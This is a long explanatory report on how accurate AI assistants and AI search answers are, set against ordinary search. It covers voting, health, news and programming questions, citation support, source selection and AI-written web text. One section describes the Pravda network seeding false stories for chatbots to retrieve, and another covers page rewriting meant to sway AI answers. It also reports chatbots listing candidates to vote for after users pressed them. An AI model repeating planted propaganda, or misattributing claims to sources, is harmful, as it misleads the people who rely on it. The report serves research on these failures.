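Suppose a voter in Michigan asks an assistant for the last day to register. The answer is correct if it gives the right date. The citation supports the answer if the linked page gives the same date, and even a correct answer can have a citation that doesn't. The voter succeeds if they register in time, which also depends on asking about the right election and noticing any mistake in the answer. The voter has learned something if they know where to find the date next time.

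Most published error rates for assistants measure only whether the answer is correct, and most come without a test of how often people would have gone wrong using an ordinary page of links. An assistant that gets 10% of questions wrong is an improvement only if people using search would have gotten more than 10% wrong.

### Programming answers since 2023

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from Stack Overflow. They pasted in each question's title, text and tags, and compared the reply sentence by sentence with the accepted human answer. ChatGPT's reply contained incorrect information in 52% of cases and was wordier than the human answer in 77%.

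The 52% figure overstates how often ChatGPT failed to help programmers. A reply counted as incorrect if it contained one wrong remark, even if its code worked. About a third of the sample also came from the least-viewed tenth of the site's questions, so obscure questions counted as much as ones that thousands of people have.

The study used the accepted human answers as the standard, so it can't give an error rate for Stack Overflow. Those answers have faults too. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined answers that had gone out of date and found that 58.4% were probably already out of date when posted. Only 20.5% were ever updated.

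Kabir and colleagues also asked twelve programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with Stack Overflow's. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, partly because they were thorough and well written, and overlooked the errors in them 39% of the time. Twelve people are too few for a precise estimate, but a beginner in a hurry would probably miss more errors than these programmers, who were rating the answers for correctness.

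Models have improved a great deal since GPT-3.5. On *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), a test of short factual questions about programming, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 46.7 out of 100 and GPT-5 averaged 62.9. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (July 2026) compared coding agents on 116 tasks. Working alone, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 91.4% correctly and GPT-5.5 completed 71.6%. GPT-5.5's score rose to 89.7% when Claude reviewed its drafts, but Claude's score fell to 82.8% when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's, so a second model's review can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

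None of these tests includes human answers from Stack Overflow. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) comes closer, because it tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Stack Overflow questions, but the researchers suspect that much of the models' success came from having seen the same questions and answers in training. The models also graded the answers, which makes small differences hard to trust. GPT-4o gave Claude's answers an average mark of 7.21, while Claude gave its own answers 5.88, a gap about five times the difference between the two models' overall averages.

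Current assistants very likely give better answers to common programming questions than ChatGPT did in 2023. Errors also usually do less harm to programmers than to people asking about medicine or voting, because programmers can test answers by running the code. The exceptions are faults that don't stop the program from working, such as security holes.

### The broadcasters' audit of news answers

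In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC audited AI assistants' answers about the news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

The EBU (2025) found at least one significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers it evaluated. It found serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. The 45% figure includes answers that got the facts right but credited them to the wrong source, though it is often quoted as an error rate.

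The EBU and BBC found a significant problem in 76% of Gemini's answers and a significant sourcing problem in 72%. Each of the other three assistants had a significant sourcing problem in fewer than 25% of its answers. If all four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35% for significant problems of any kind and 17% for significant sourcing problems.

The audit partly repeated a BBC study published in February 2025, which found significant problems in 51% of answers to questions about the BBC's own news. In the audit, less than a year later, the BBC's figure was 37%, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals. Some of that fall could come from different questions or graders. The broadcasters want to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

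The graders worked for organisations that compete with assistants for an audience and are asking regulators to act against them. This doesn't make their judgements wrong, but a broadcaster has more reason than a reader to care whether an assistant credits a fact to the right outlet. The audit also didn't compare assistants with search by checking what a reader would have believed after skimming ten headlines on a results page.

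The 20% figure for major accuracy problems seems high compared with the news test described earlier, in which assistants with web access answered 89–97% of five-option questions correctly. That test, run in 2026, used newer assistants. They also only had to choose the right option, whereas the journalists could object to any detail in an answer several paragraphs long.

### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

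In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, published by the public radio network NPR the day before the American midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. The main evidence came from an ongoing study for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, in which researchers put voters' questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity, and Google's Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews.

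In October, 13.9% of chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In 5.9%, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

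The seven products differed widely in accuracy. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven answered the same number of questions, the other four were wrong or out of date about 7% of the time on average, so the Google products probably did much better than the overall average.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had compared Claude's answers there with those on its website and found them similar. In 2024, Meta and Google also objected to the use of developer interfaces in a study, reported that year by VOA, that judged 51% of chatbots' election answers inaccurate.

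A fall from 51% to 13.9% looks like rapid progress, but other results from the same period show how much depends on the questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test of four chatbots by the company Forum AI, and The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, gives a second figure from the October study:

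| Source | Questions | Answers with errors |
|---|---|---|
| VOA, 2024 | Elections | 51% inaccurate |
| Bloomberg Government, May 2026 | Elections | Nearly 36% with at least one factual error |
| Bot Mutiny, October 2026 | Voting logistics | 13.9% wrong or outdated |
| The Stochastic Parrot, October 2026 | All voter questions | 5.1% |

The last two rows come from the same chatbots in the same month. The error rate for all voter questions is less than half the rate for questions about logistics, where rules differ between states and change between elections. Forum AI also reported that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but assessing bias and choice of sources involves a good deal of judgement.

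Groups that have followed the subject over time provide better evidence of progress. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that chatbots now avoid some of the obvious mistakes of earlier models but give voters less complete information than state and local sources do. States United, an organisation that works on election rules, similarly found that answers from Google and ChatGPT were technically accurate but often incomplete, for example because they did not direct voters to official sources.

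An audit can also find fewer errors because a company has stopped answering some questions. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that from about 2 February 2026, partway through its study, Google replaced many written answers to election questions with lists of links. That change would reduce the number of false statements counted, even if the remaining written answers were no more accurate.

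For voting logistics, search would probably prove more accurate than assistants if the two were compared. The state's election office publishes the correct date, and voters who open its page will almost always get it right. An assistant that is wrong 14% of the time is less accurate than that page, though it may be better than a social media post or no information.

### Factual errors in AI Overviews

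In October 2025, the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a standard set of short factual questions. It repeated the test in February 2026, after Google had moved the overviews from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. The share of correct overviews rose from 85% to 91%, according to Search Engine Land.

Their citations got worse at the same time. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the linked pages failed to confirm 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. Combining the two results gives the share of overviews that were correct and that a reader could also have checked:

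| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 91% |
| Confirmed by the links, among correct answers | 63% | 44% |
| Correct and confirmed, among all answers | 54% | 40% |

Google said the study had "serious holes". One possible weakness is how the answers were checked. Oumi, which sells AI tools, developed HallOumi, a program that judges whether a source supports a statement. Researchers at Northwestern University later found that HallOumi agreed with human judges on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the people found support that HallOumi had missed. If Oumi used HallOumi for the Google test, the 56% is probably too high. But a strict checker can't easily explain the rise from 37%, since it would presumably have been just as strict in October.

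Search Engine Land estimates that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong, based on Google's 5 trillion searches a year. An error rate of 9% would mean about 50 million wrong answers an hour. The calculation assumes that people's searches are as difficult as SimpleQA's questions and that every search gets an overview, but fewer than half did in Agarwal and Sen's data.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected overviews in March and April 2026 for searches that were popular at the time. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the cited pages. The pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims and, at least in the text the researchers could retrieve, did not address another 7.0%.

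An error rate of 11% per claim can mean a much higher rate per answer. The researchers ran 55,393 searches, and 13.7% of them produced an overview, or about 7,600 overviews with 13 claims each. An average overview therefore contains one or two claims that its sources don't support. If these claims were spread randomly, nearly four in five overviews would contain at least one. They probably cluster in the worse overviews, which would bring the share closer to the half that Oumi reports for its own sample.

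### Overviews on health questions

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues at Northwestern, 2026) tested Google's AI overviews on medical questions between 16 and 18 September 2026. The study took 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and entered them into Google word for word through an automated service. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions.

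Doctors wrote a marking scheme for each question in HealthBench. An answer gains points for useful statements, such as that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses points for dangerous ones, such as advice to double a dose of the blood thinner warfarin after missing one. An OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, marked the answers. In an earlier check, it had agreed with doctors slightly more closely than doctors agreed with one another.

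Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. An overview also misses points when it leaves out something true, so the accuracy score doesn't mean that 46% of their medical statements were false. More worryingly, on questions for which the doctors had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of overviews made that claim.

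The cited pages supported only an estimated 56.7% of the statements with a citation, after correction for HallOumi's mistakes. For example, one overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, which none of the cited pages recommended. Among overviews on high-risk questions, 17.6% had no citation, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones.

Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how accurate an overview was and how well its citations supported it. A reader who checks the links learns whether Google reported its sources faithfully, but this seems to be a poor guide to whether the medical advice is right.

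The 56.7% estimate is much lower than the 89% implied by Xu and colleagues' results, probably mainly because the questions differ. Popular searches are often about sport, celebrities or the day's news, where one article can confirm most of an answer, whereas medical advice combines more sources and more caveats.

The study compares the quality of the pages that overviews cite with that of Google's top five results, but it scores only the overviews against the doctors' criteria. It therefore doesn't show whether a patient would have done better by reading the ordinary results. The typical question had 12 criteria, and someone who opened a single page would probably also have missed information needed to meet many of them.

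### Hard questions and everyday error

Researchers choose difficult questions because a test that every product passes can't distinguish good products from bad ones. SimpleQA consists of questions about obscure facts, and a typical HealthBench question is 31 words long, far longer than most Google searches. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) gave each of six models 400 election prompts covering ten states, chosen partly because their election rules had recently changed or faced legal challenges. These are sensible ways to find weaknesses, but they produce higher error rates than people would see in everyday use.

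An assistant's error rate can be much higher on a test of hard questions than in everyday use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant is wrong on 15% of hard questions and 1% of easy ones. Its error rate is 15% on a test made up entirely of hard questions, but if only one in ten of the questions people actually ask is hard, its everyday error rate is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.4%.

Nobody outside the companies knows the real mix of questions, so outsiders cannot make this correction properly. A low average error rate can also be misleading, because the hard questions include many that people most need answered correctly. Few people ask about voter registration deadlines on a given day, but a wrong answer can keep them from voting.

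Some tests overstate assistants' accuracy. Models may have seen the answers in training, as with the Stack Overflow questions, and the test questions are clearly written, whereas real users leave out details.

### Chatbots against search results

The gains described so far are over earlier AI systems. Showing a gain over search requires grading search results too, as NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) did. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

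In July 2026 the researchers put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines. The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time and left it unchallenged less often than the search results did. The AI summaries at the top of results pages corrected it more than half of the time, but left it unchallenged more often than the ordinary results did.

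NPR's comparison was lenient toward search. It counted a results page as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so a page with nine misleading links and one good one passed, even though a user might easily have opened a misleading one. Chatbots still did better, which is good evidence that they help people who have heard a false story and want to check it. The comparison was also lenient toward chatbots, because an answer passed if it raised doubts anywhere. Meta AI, for example, repeated a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France and cast doubt on it only in the sixth paragraph.

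The accuracy of AI summaries depends heavily on the product. Google's overviews appeared on all but three of the 30 questions and corrected most of the false stories. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed most of the time, but they appeared on fewer than half of the questions, so this estimate is based on very few cases. Microsoft no longer shows summaries for the failed searches that NPR shared with it.

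Google correctly called the questions rare and unrepresentative, so the result shows little about how chatbots compare with search on recipes or train times. Questions about recent false stories favour chatbots because answering them means comparing sources, which a list of links leaves to the reader.

### What users do with a wrong answer

Grading a results page doesn't show what a person would conclude from it. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. The researchers worked for Microsoft, which makes both kinds of tool. They recruited 90 Americans online and randomly gave each either a search engine built on Bing or a GPT-3.5 tool that answered questions but did not hold a conversation.

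Each person chose from five pairs of cars, looking for the one in each pair with more cargo space relative to its length. The first four pairs were popular models that the AI tool usually described correctly. The fifth included the Toyota 4Runner, for which the tool tended to give the cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down.

| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
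| Right choice, first four tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right choice, fifth task | 93% | 47% |

The first four tasks took people half as long with the AI tool, and the small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. On the fifth task, the tool cut their success rate by half. People who used it rated its reliability as highly as search engine users rated the search engine's, which suggests that most never noticed the error. They rated the experience much higher, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.10 for the search engine.

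The tool's users chose correctly 3 percentage points more often than search users on each routine task, but 46 points less often on the misleading one. As a rough estimate, they would make fewer right choices overall if more than about 6% of their tasks were misleading (3 ÷ (3 + 46) ≈ 0.06). The threshold could be lower, since the 3-point gain may not be real. Some people would accept slightly worse choices to finish in half the time, at least for a task like this one, which was to choose a car for an imaginary delivery business.

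The experiment exaggerates the problem in one way, because the misleading task always came last. The tool had mostly been right in the four tasks before it, so people had learned to trust it. But people who use a good assistant every day may learn to trust it in the same way. As errors become rarer, people have less reason to check, and a remaining error is more likely to go unnoticed. Pew found that people rarely clicked the links in overviews, which also suggests that checking is uncommon.

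Spatharioti and colleagues found a partial remedy in a second experiment with 120 people, who all used the same AI tool, now based on GPT-3. For some of them, the tool highlighted in red any measurement to which the model had assigned a probability of 50% or less. On the misleading task, 26% of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlighting and 58% of those who also saw the more certain figures highlighted in green. The difference came mostly from follow-up questions. Of the 19 people without highlighting who had asked for the whole comparison at once in both of the last two tasks, only 2 asked a useful follow-up.

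The remedy works only if the model is less certain when it is wrong, because otherwise users get no warning. The researchers set up this condition by supplying the correct measurements for everything except the first question of the final task.

### Why a good model can leave its users wrong

Benchmarks score a model's replies to complete, carefully written questions. In ordinary use, a person has to decide what to ask, include everything important, understand the reply and act on it, and some accuracy can be lost at each step.

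For example, suppose a model has a published score of 95% on questions that contain all the necessary details, but is right 50% of the time when details are missing. If users supply the details in 60% of cases, the answers they receive are right 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77% of the time. If they also misread or misapply one correct answer in ten, they end up with the right answer about 69% of the time.

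The car experiment shows that the wording of a question can matter a lot. Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 asked only one question in the final task. Of these, 23 got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car, and most of them had pasted the instructions into the tool. The other 7, most of whom had reworded the instructions, got the correct answer and chose the right car. All 11 people who asked four or more questions were also right.

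Wording affected the answers when NPR tested whether five chatbots would tell people how to vote. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, in which the reporters often added that the user was in a hurry, all but Gemini listed candidates to consider for some of the voters the reporters had invented.

Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better response. People who know such techniques may well do better with an assistant than its average score suggests, while those who accept the first reply do worse.

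The gap between test queries and what people actually type could be especially large for health questions. Agnoli and colleagues gave Google full descriptions of the patient's situation from HealthBench, but someone with a headache may type only three words. Their results may therefore be too pessimistic for simple questions and too optimistic for people who describe complicated problems badly.

### What people learn

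People may get the right answer but learn little in the process. The evidence on learning is mixed, partly because studies test different kinds of knowledge.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated that about one in eight British voters turned to chatbots for information around the 2024 general election. It then tested how looking up political issues affected people's knowledge, and found that those who used chatbots learned about as much as those who used search engines. This is reassuring about misinformation, since chatbots that often misled people should have produced smaller gains.

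People who use AI assistants may learn less deeply. *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, a study of students' writing, describes an experiment in which people researched a subject online with either a search engine or ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort, while the search engine users appeared to engage with the material in more depth. In another experiment it describes, undergraduates who used ChatGPT said they were more engaged but scored lower on a test than students who used traditional study methods.

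These results are compatible with the political one. People can learn the main facts about a policy from either source, so their scores on a test of facts will differ little. Searching also makes them choose between pages, notice where the pages disagree and put the argument together themselves. An assistant's answer does most of this for them, which saves effort for someone who only wants to know which car has more space, but a student writing an essay needs the practice.

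## The sources that assistants cite

An assistant that compares pages for its user can give a good answer only if it finds good pages. Companies don't publish exactly how their systems pick sources, but AI search usually follows the same steps, and a weak source can get in at any step.

### How a page gets into an answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant for the best standing desk for a very tall person.

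1. The model turns the question into several search queries, such as "standing desk maximum height". A narrow query may match few good pages.
2. A search engine returns pages for each query. One may be a desk maker's own list of the ten best desks, with its own product at the top.
3. The system splits the pages into passages and ranks them by how well they match the question. A false passage can match as closely as a true one.
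4. The model writes an answer from the best-ranked passages, and may leave out a caveat or blend two sources that disagree.
5. The system attaches links, sometimes to a page that doesn't contain the claim.

In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman and colleagues report asking Google whether Jake Paul or Anthony Joshua had won their boxing match in December 2025, hours before it took place. The AI Overview answered that Paul had won and cited several pages. Only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, made that claim.

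### Overlap with Google's top results

Grossman and colleagues compared Google's ordinary search results, its AI Overviews and its Gemini 2.5 Flash model on 11,500 queries that month. Each cited about nine pages on average. Of all the pages that appeared in either the ordinary results or the overview, 18% appeared in both, or about three pages for two lists of nine. Gemini's overlap was 16% with the ordinary results and 11% with the overviews.

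Other researchers report different amounts of overlap, partly because they count different things. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, counted websites instead of pages. In September 2025, 53% of the websites cited in overviews were missing from Google's top ten results and 27% from its top 100. On popular searches in spring 2026, nearly 30% of the websites cited in overviews were missing from the first page, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. For medical questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews cited 44.4% of the top five ordinary results. The lowest overlap comes from a company's test of 15,000 prompts, summarised in *User First Intelligence* (2026). On average, 12% of the pages cited by ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity ranked in Google's top ten for the same prompt.

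Low overlap doesn't show that the assistants choose bad sources. When Grossman and colleagues checked 100 queries, Bing's ordinary results resembled Google's even less than the overviews did, but that doesn't prove Bing is unreliable. The additional sources also didn't give people much more information. Kirsten and colleagues listed the main ideas that came up for each question and found that AI answers covered 71–78% of them, against 78% for Google's first ten results.

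The cited pages also change more over time than ordinary search results do. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their searches after about two months, 45% of the pages in Google's ordinary results were the same, compared with 18% of those cited in overviews.

### Large sites, small sites and sites that block

Studies disagree about whether AI search favours less popular websites. In Grossman and colleagues' data, the 1,000 most popular websites supplied 37.8% of Google's ordinary results, 36.5% of the pages cited in overviews and 27.9% of those cited by Gemini. Kirsten and colleagues also found that AI systems mostly cited less popular sites. But in *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found that overviews linked to the top 1,000 sites more often than ordinary results did. They ran about 12,000 searches in 2024 and again in 2025, eventually in 243 countries. They used a different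 popularity ranking and many more countries, which could easily reverse a gap as small as the 1.3 percentage points between overviews and ordinary results in Grossman and colleagues' data. Gemini's tendency to cite less popular sites is clearer.

Publishers' own choices partly explain Gemini's preference. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC and Reuters, all of which block Google-Extended. Blocking therefore removes a publisher from Gemini's answers and leaves Gemini with fewer reputable sources. Overviews also cited the blocking sites less often, although Google says the setting doesn't affect Overviews.

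### Wikipedia, Reddit, news and company pages

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared the sources for 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google. They also put the questions to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with web search turned on.

| Share of cited pages | Google's ordinary results | AI Overviews | GPT-4o mini with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media and forums | 13.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
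| Encyclopedias and reference sites | about 10% | about 10% | 27.3% |
| News | about 2% | about 2% | 7.2% |
| Government and institutions | 7–9% | 7–9% | 7–9% |

Reddit appeared in Google's ordinary results for 42% of the questions but in overviews for 7%. Wikipedia appeared in ordinary results for 81% and in overviews for 28%. The overview percentages seem to be out of all the questions, including the 42% for which Google showed no overview. If so, nearly half of the overviews cited Wikipedia and about an eighth cited Reddit. The Wikipedia figures are probably higher than in everyday use, because Google built this collection from searches that had brought up a Wikipedia page.

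The sources that assistants cite depend on the subject and the product. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The 25 most-cited websites received 23.8% of all citations. Within this group, government sites received about 8% of all citations, Wikipedia received 3.6%, and social media, including Reddit and YouTube, received 2%. The group included very few news outlets.

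Company pages are harder to count because researchers classify them differently. Kirsten and colleagues found that OpenAI's models relied heavily on corporate websites and encyclopedias and used forums less than Google did. On medical questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews included more commercial health publishers than the ordinary results did, and fewer university hospitals and government health services. A commercial page can be accurate, but its publisher may be selling the treatment it describes.

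### Political balance and reliability

Aral and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that grades news sites. They found that overviews cited more low-credibility sites and fewer high-credibility ones than ordinary results did. With 2.8 million search results, though, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. Grossman and colleagues used the same ratings for questions about American politicians, and their figures give an idea of the size. Sites rated medium or low made up 10.6% of the rated sources in ordinary results, 11.4% in overviews and 15.0% in Gemini's answers. Only about half of the sources had a rating, and the unrated ones may well be less credible.

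In Aral and colleagues' data, overviews also cited fewer left-leaning sites, and more right-leaning and centrist ones, than ordinary results did. Earlier research, reviewed in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), found that Google's ordinary results tended to favour left-leaning outlets, so the overviews may be closer to the middle rather than right-leaning.

### Cited, visited and supported

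A website that appears often in AI answers may get few visitors from them. AI Overviews cited about nine pages each in December 2025, and in Agarwal and Sen's experiment a month later, people clicked two or three cited links per 100 searches that showed an overview. At those rates, a page gets roughly one visit for every 300 to 450 times it is cited. The sites that do get visits often offer something the answer can't replace, which may be why online tools do relatively well in ChatGPT's referrals.

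A cited page can also have little influence on the answer. Huang and colleagues broke answers into single claims and used a language model to check which cited pages contained them. In overviews, forum and social media pages supported 22 percentage points fewer of the claims than other cited pages did. An overview that lists a Reddit thread may therefore contain little of what people said there. Some of the gap may come from the method, which looked for the best-matching passage on each page and so favoured long pages.

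A cited page may be relevant to the answer without supporting the sentence it is attached to. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of four AI search engines, which found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements. The 2026 studies of overviews described earlier found higher shares, though only slightly higher on medical questions.

Aral and colleagues describe a large experiment in which adding references raised people's trust in AI search results, even when the references were wrong or invented. The effect was stronger among people with less education.

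### Writing pages for AI answers

Website owners began trying to influence AI assistants' answers almost as soon as the assistants appeared. In 2023 Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues named the practice generative engine optimisation. They reported that adding quotations, statistics and references to a page could make it up to 40% more visible in AI answers.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the best evidence, a benchmark that tested various ways of rewriting pages in six subject areas, using about 1,900 queries and 16,360 documents. Only 3 of the 54 combinations of method and subject clearly helped, and none of those was for question answering. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, chance alone would produce one or two apparent successes. Gains also shrank as more pages used the same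 method, because a change that every competing page makes gives none of them an advantage.

Systems that learn what a particular model tends to select do better than fixed recipes. The same survey reports that in online shopping, ten of fifteen common recipes had no effect or made things worse, but rewriting instructions worked when a program had improved them by trial and error. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) also reports that its system, AutoGEO, made consistent gains over earlier methods.

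Most of these experiments give the model a fixed set of pages, so they test whether a rewritten page does better once the system has found it, not whether the system finds it. Outside the laboratory, random variation also makes it hard to tell whether a rewrite has worked. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same search twice at the same moment, about a third of the pages cited in the two overviews appeared in only one of them. A site owner who checks once before rewriting a page and once afterwards could easily mistake this variation for an improvement.

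A company that can't improve one page can publish hundreds of pages instead. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention brands that post AI-written lists of the best products and rank their own first. These lists cost little to make and closely match questions like the one about desks.

### Propaganda written for models

The best-known attempt to influence assistants on a political subject is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. Few people read them, and one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network's main target was probably AI models rather than people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The following month NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their replies, according to Meduza's *Russian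 disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

NewsGuard chose stories that it knew the network had published, and most people will never ask about them, so the result doesn't mean that a third of what chatbots say about Russia is propaganda. Heise's *Poisoning training data* notes that NewsGuard has also faced criticism.

A team from Manchester and Bern found much less when it tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. Only 5% of replies repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. The team attributed these results mainly to data voids rather than grooming. Data voids are subjects with so few reliable pages that a search mostly finds unreliable ones. The Pravda sites might then turn up in answers even if nobody had designed them to.

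*Talking points*, an ISD investigation (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), supports that explanation. Assistants cited pro-Kremlin sources far more often when asked about NATO or peace talks than when asked about Ukrainian refugees, and the language of the question hardly mattered, according to Ridl. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek cited such sources more often than Gemini did.

If an assistant retrieves false stories through search, a company can stop this immediately by excluding the sites that carry them, but blocking the sites won't remove stories that the model absorbed in training. Neither test separates the two routes cleanly, but a data void is mostly a retrieval problem, and honest publishers could also help to fill it. Excluding sites may be difficult when a campaign is elaborate. Lawfare describes how stories from one Russian operation, Storm-1516, spread through so many sites that they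 eventually reached search results and AI answers. By then, the stories also appeared on sites that a company wouldn't think to exclude.

### How much of the web AI has written

Estimates of how much web text is AI-written differ widely, even between two studies that sampled the same public web archive, Common Crawl, and used the same free detector, Open Pangram. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI had written or edited text on 24% of all pages in August, and on 33% of English-only pages.

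Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's mistakes, but this correction explains only a little of the gap. In tests, Open Pangram caught about 72% of English text written entirely by AI, and in the Pew study it wrongly flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Correcting Pew's 10% for these error rates gives (10 − 1) ÷ (72 − 1), or about 13%.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the detector's threshold for counting a page as AI-written. Pew Research Center matched its threshold to the stricter commercial version of the detector. Visokay and colleagues' version flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, so it was more sensitive and would also catch more pages that AI had only lightly edited. They also left out pages with very little text, which Pew may have counted as human-written. The 10% may therefore be a better estimate of pages that AI mostly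 wrote, and the 33% of pages that it had any part in.

The share is much higher among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10–15% of pages carry a date. Graphite looked only at articles and lists, and found that about half of the new ones were written mainly by AI. That share has been level since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Visokay and colleagues found that the share of AI text on the whole web was rising faster than before. Both findings can be true, because the whole web includes product pages, which Graphite didn't count, and old pages, which make up less of the web each year.

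Most AI-generated text is on pages that few people see. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 it was on about 6% of .gov and .edu pages but 29.5% of .com pages. It was on 11.6% of pages on the best-connected websites and 27.5% of pages on the least connected.

Detectors are much less reliable on individual pages and in languages other than English. Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI text in a test of non-English writing. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested a commercial version on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, and it missed 31% of them.

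They then ran the detector on the pages that the four assistants had cited. Of the pages they could read, it classed about 16% as AI-written, with the highest share for Copilot, at nearly 28%. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages as in the trial, the true figure is about 23%. This is roughly what one would expect from picking pages at random, so the assistants don't seem to be very good at avoiding AI-written pages.

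### Whether retrieval prefers AI-written text

Retrieval systems could make matters worse if they ranked AI-written text above equally relevant human writing. Researchers test for this by having a model rewrite human passages without changing their meaning, then checking which version a system ranks higher. Neural retrievers, which use a trained model to compare the meaning of texts, can rank the AI version higher. Older systems that match keywords do not consistently rank either version higher, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

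One explanation is that AI text is more predictable, and neural retrievers seem to rank predictable text higher. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) attributes the bias to training instead. Retrievers learn from examples of relevant and irrelevant passages, and the relevant ones happen to share surface features with AI writing, so retrievers learn to treat those features as signs of relevance. If this is right, better training examples should reduce the bias.

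The preference is probably weaker in real search engines, which also consider a site's reputation. In an earlier Graphite study, 86% of the articles in Google's results were written by people, according to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026). TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds* adds that most AI-written articles appeared in neither Google's results nor ChatGPT's answers. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to AI, because older articles, most of which were written by people, have had more time to collect links.

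### Spam in conventional search

None of these tricks is new. Website owners have stuffed pages with keywords and bought links for as long as search engines have ranked pages, and Google has repeatedly changed its ranking to stop them. AI search gets some of that protection because it usually starts from a search engine's results.

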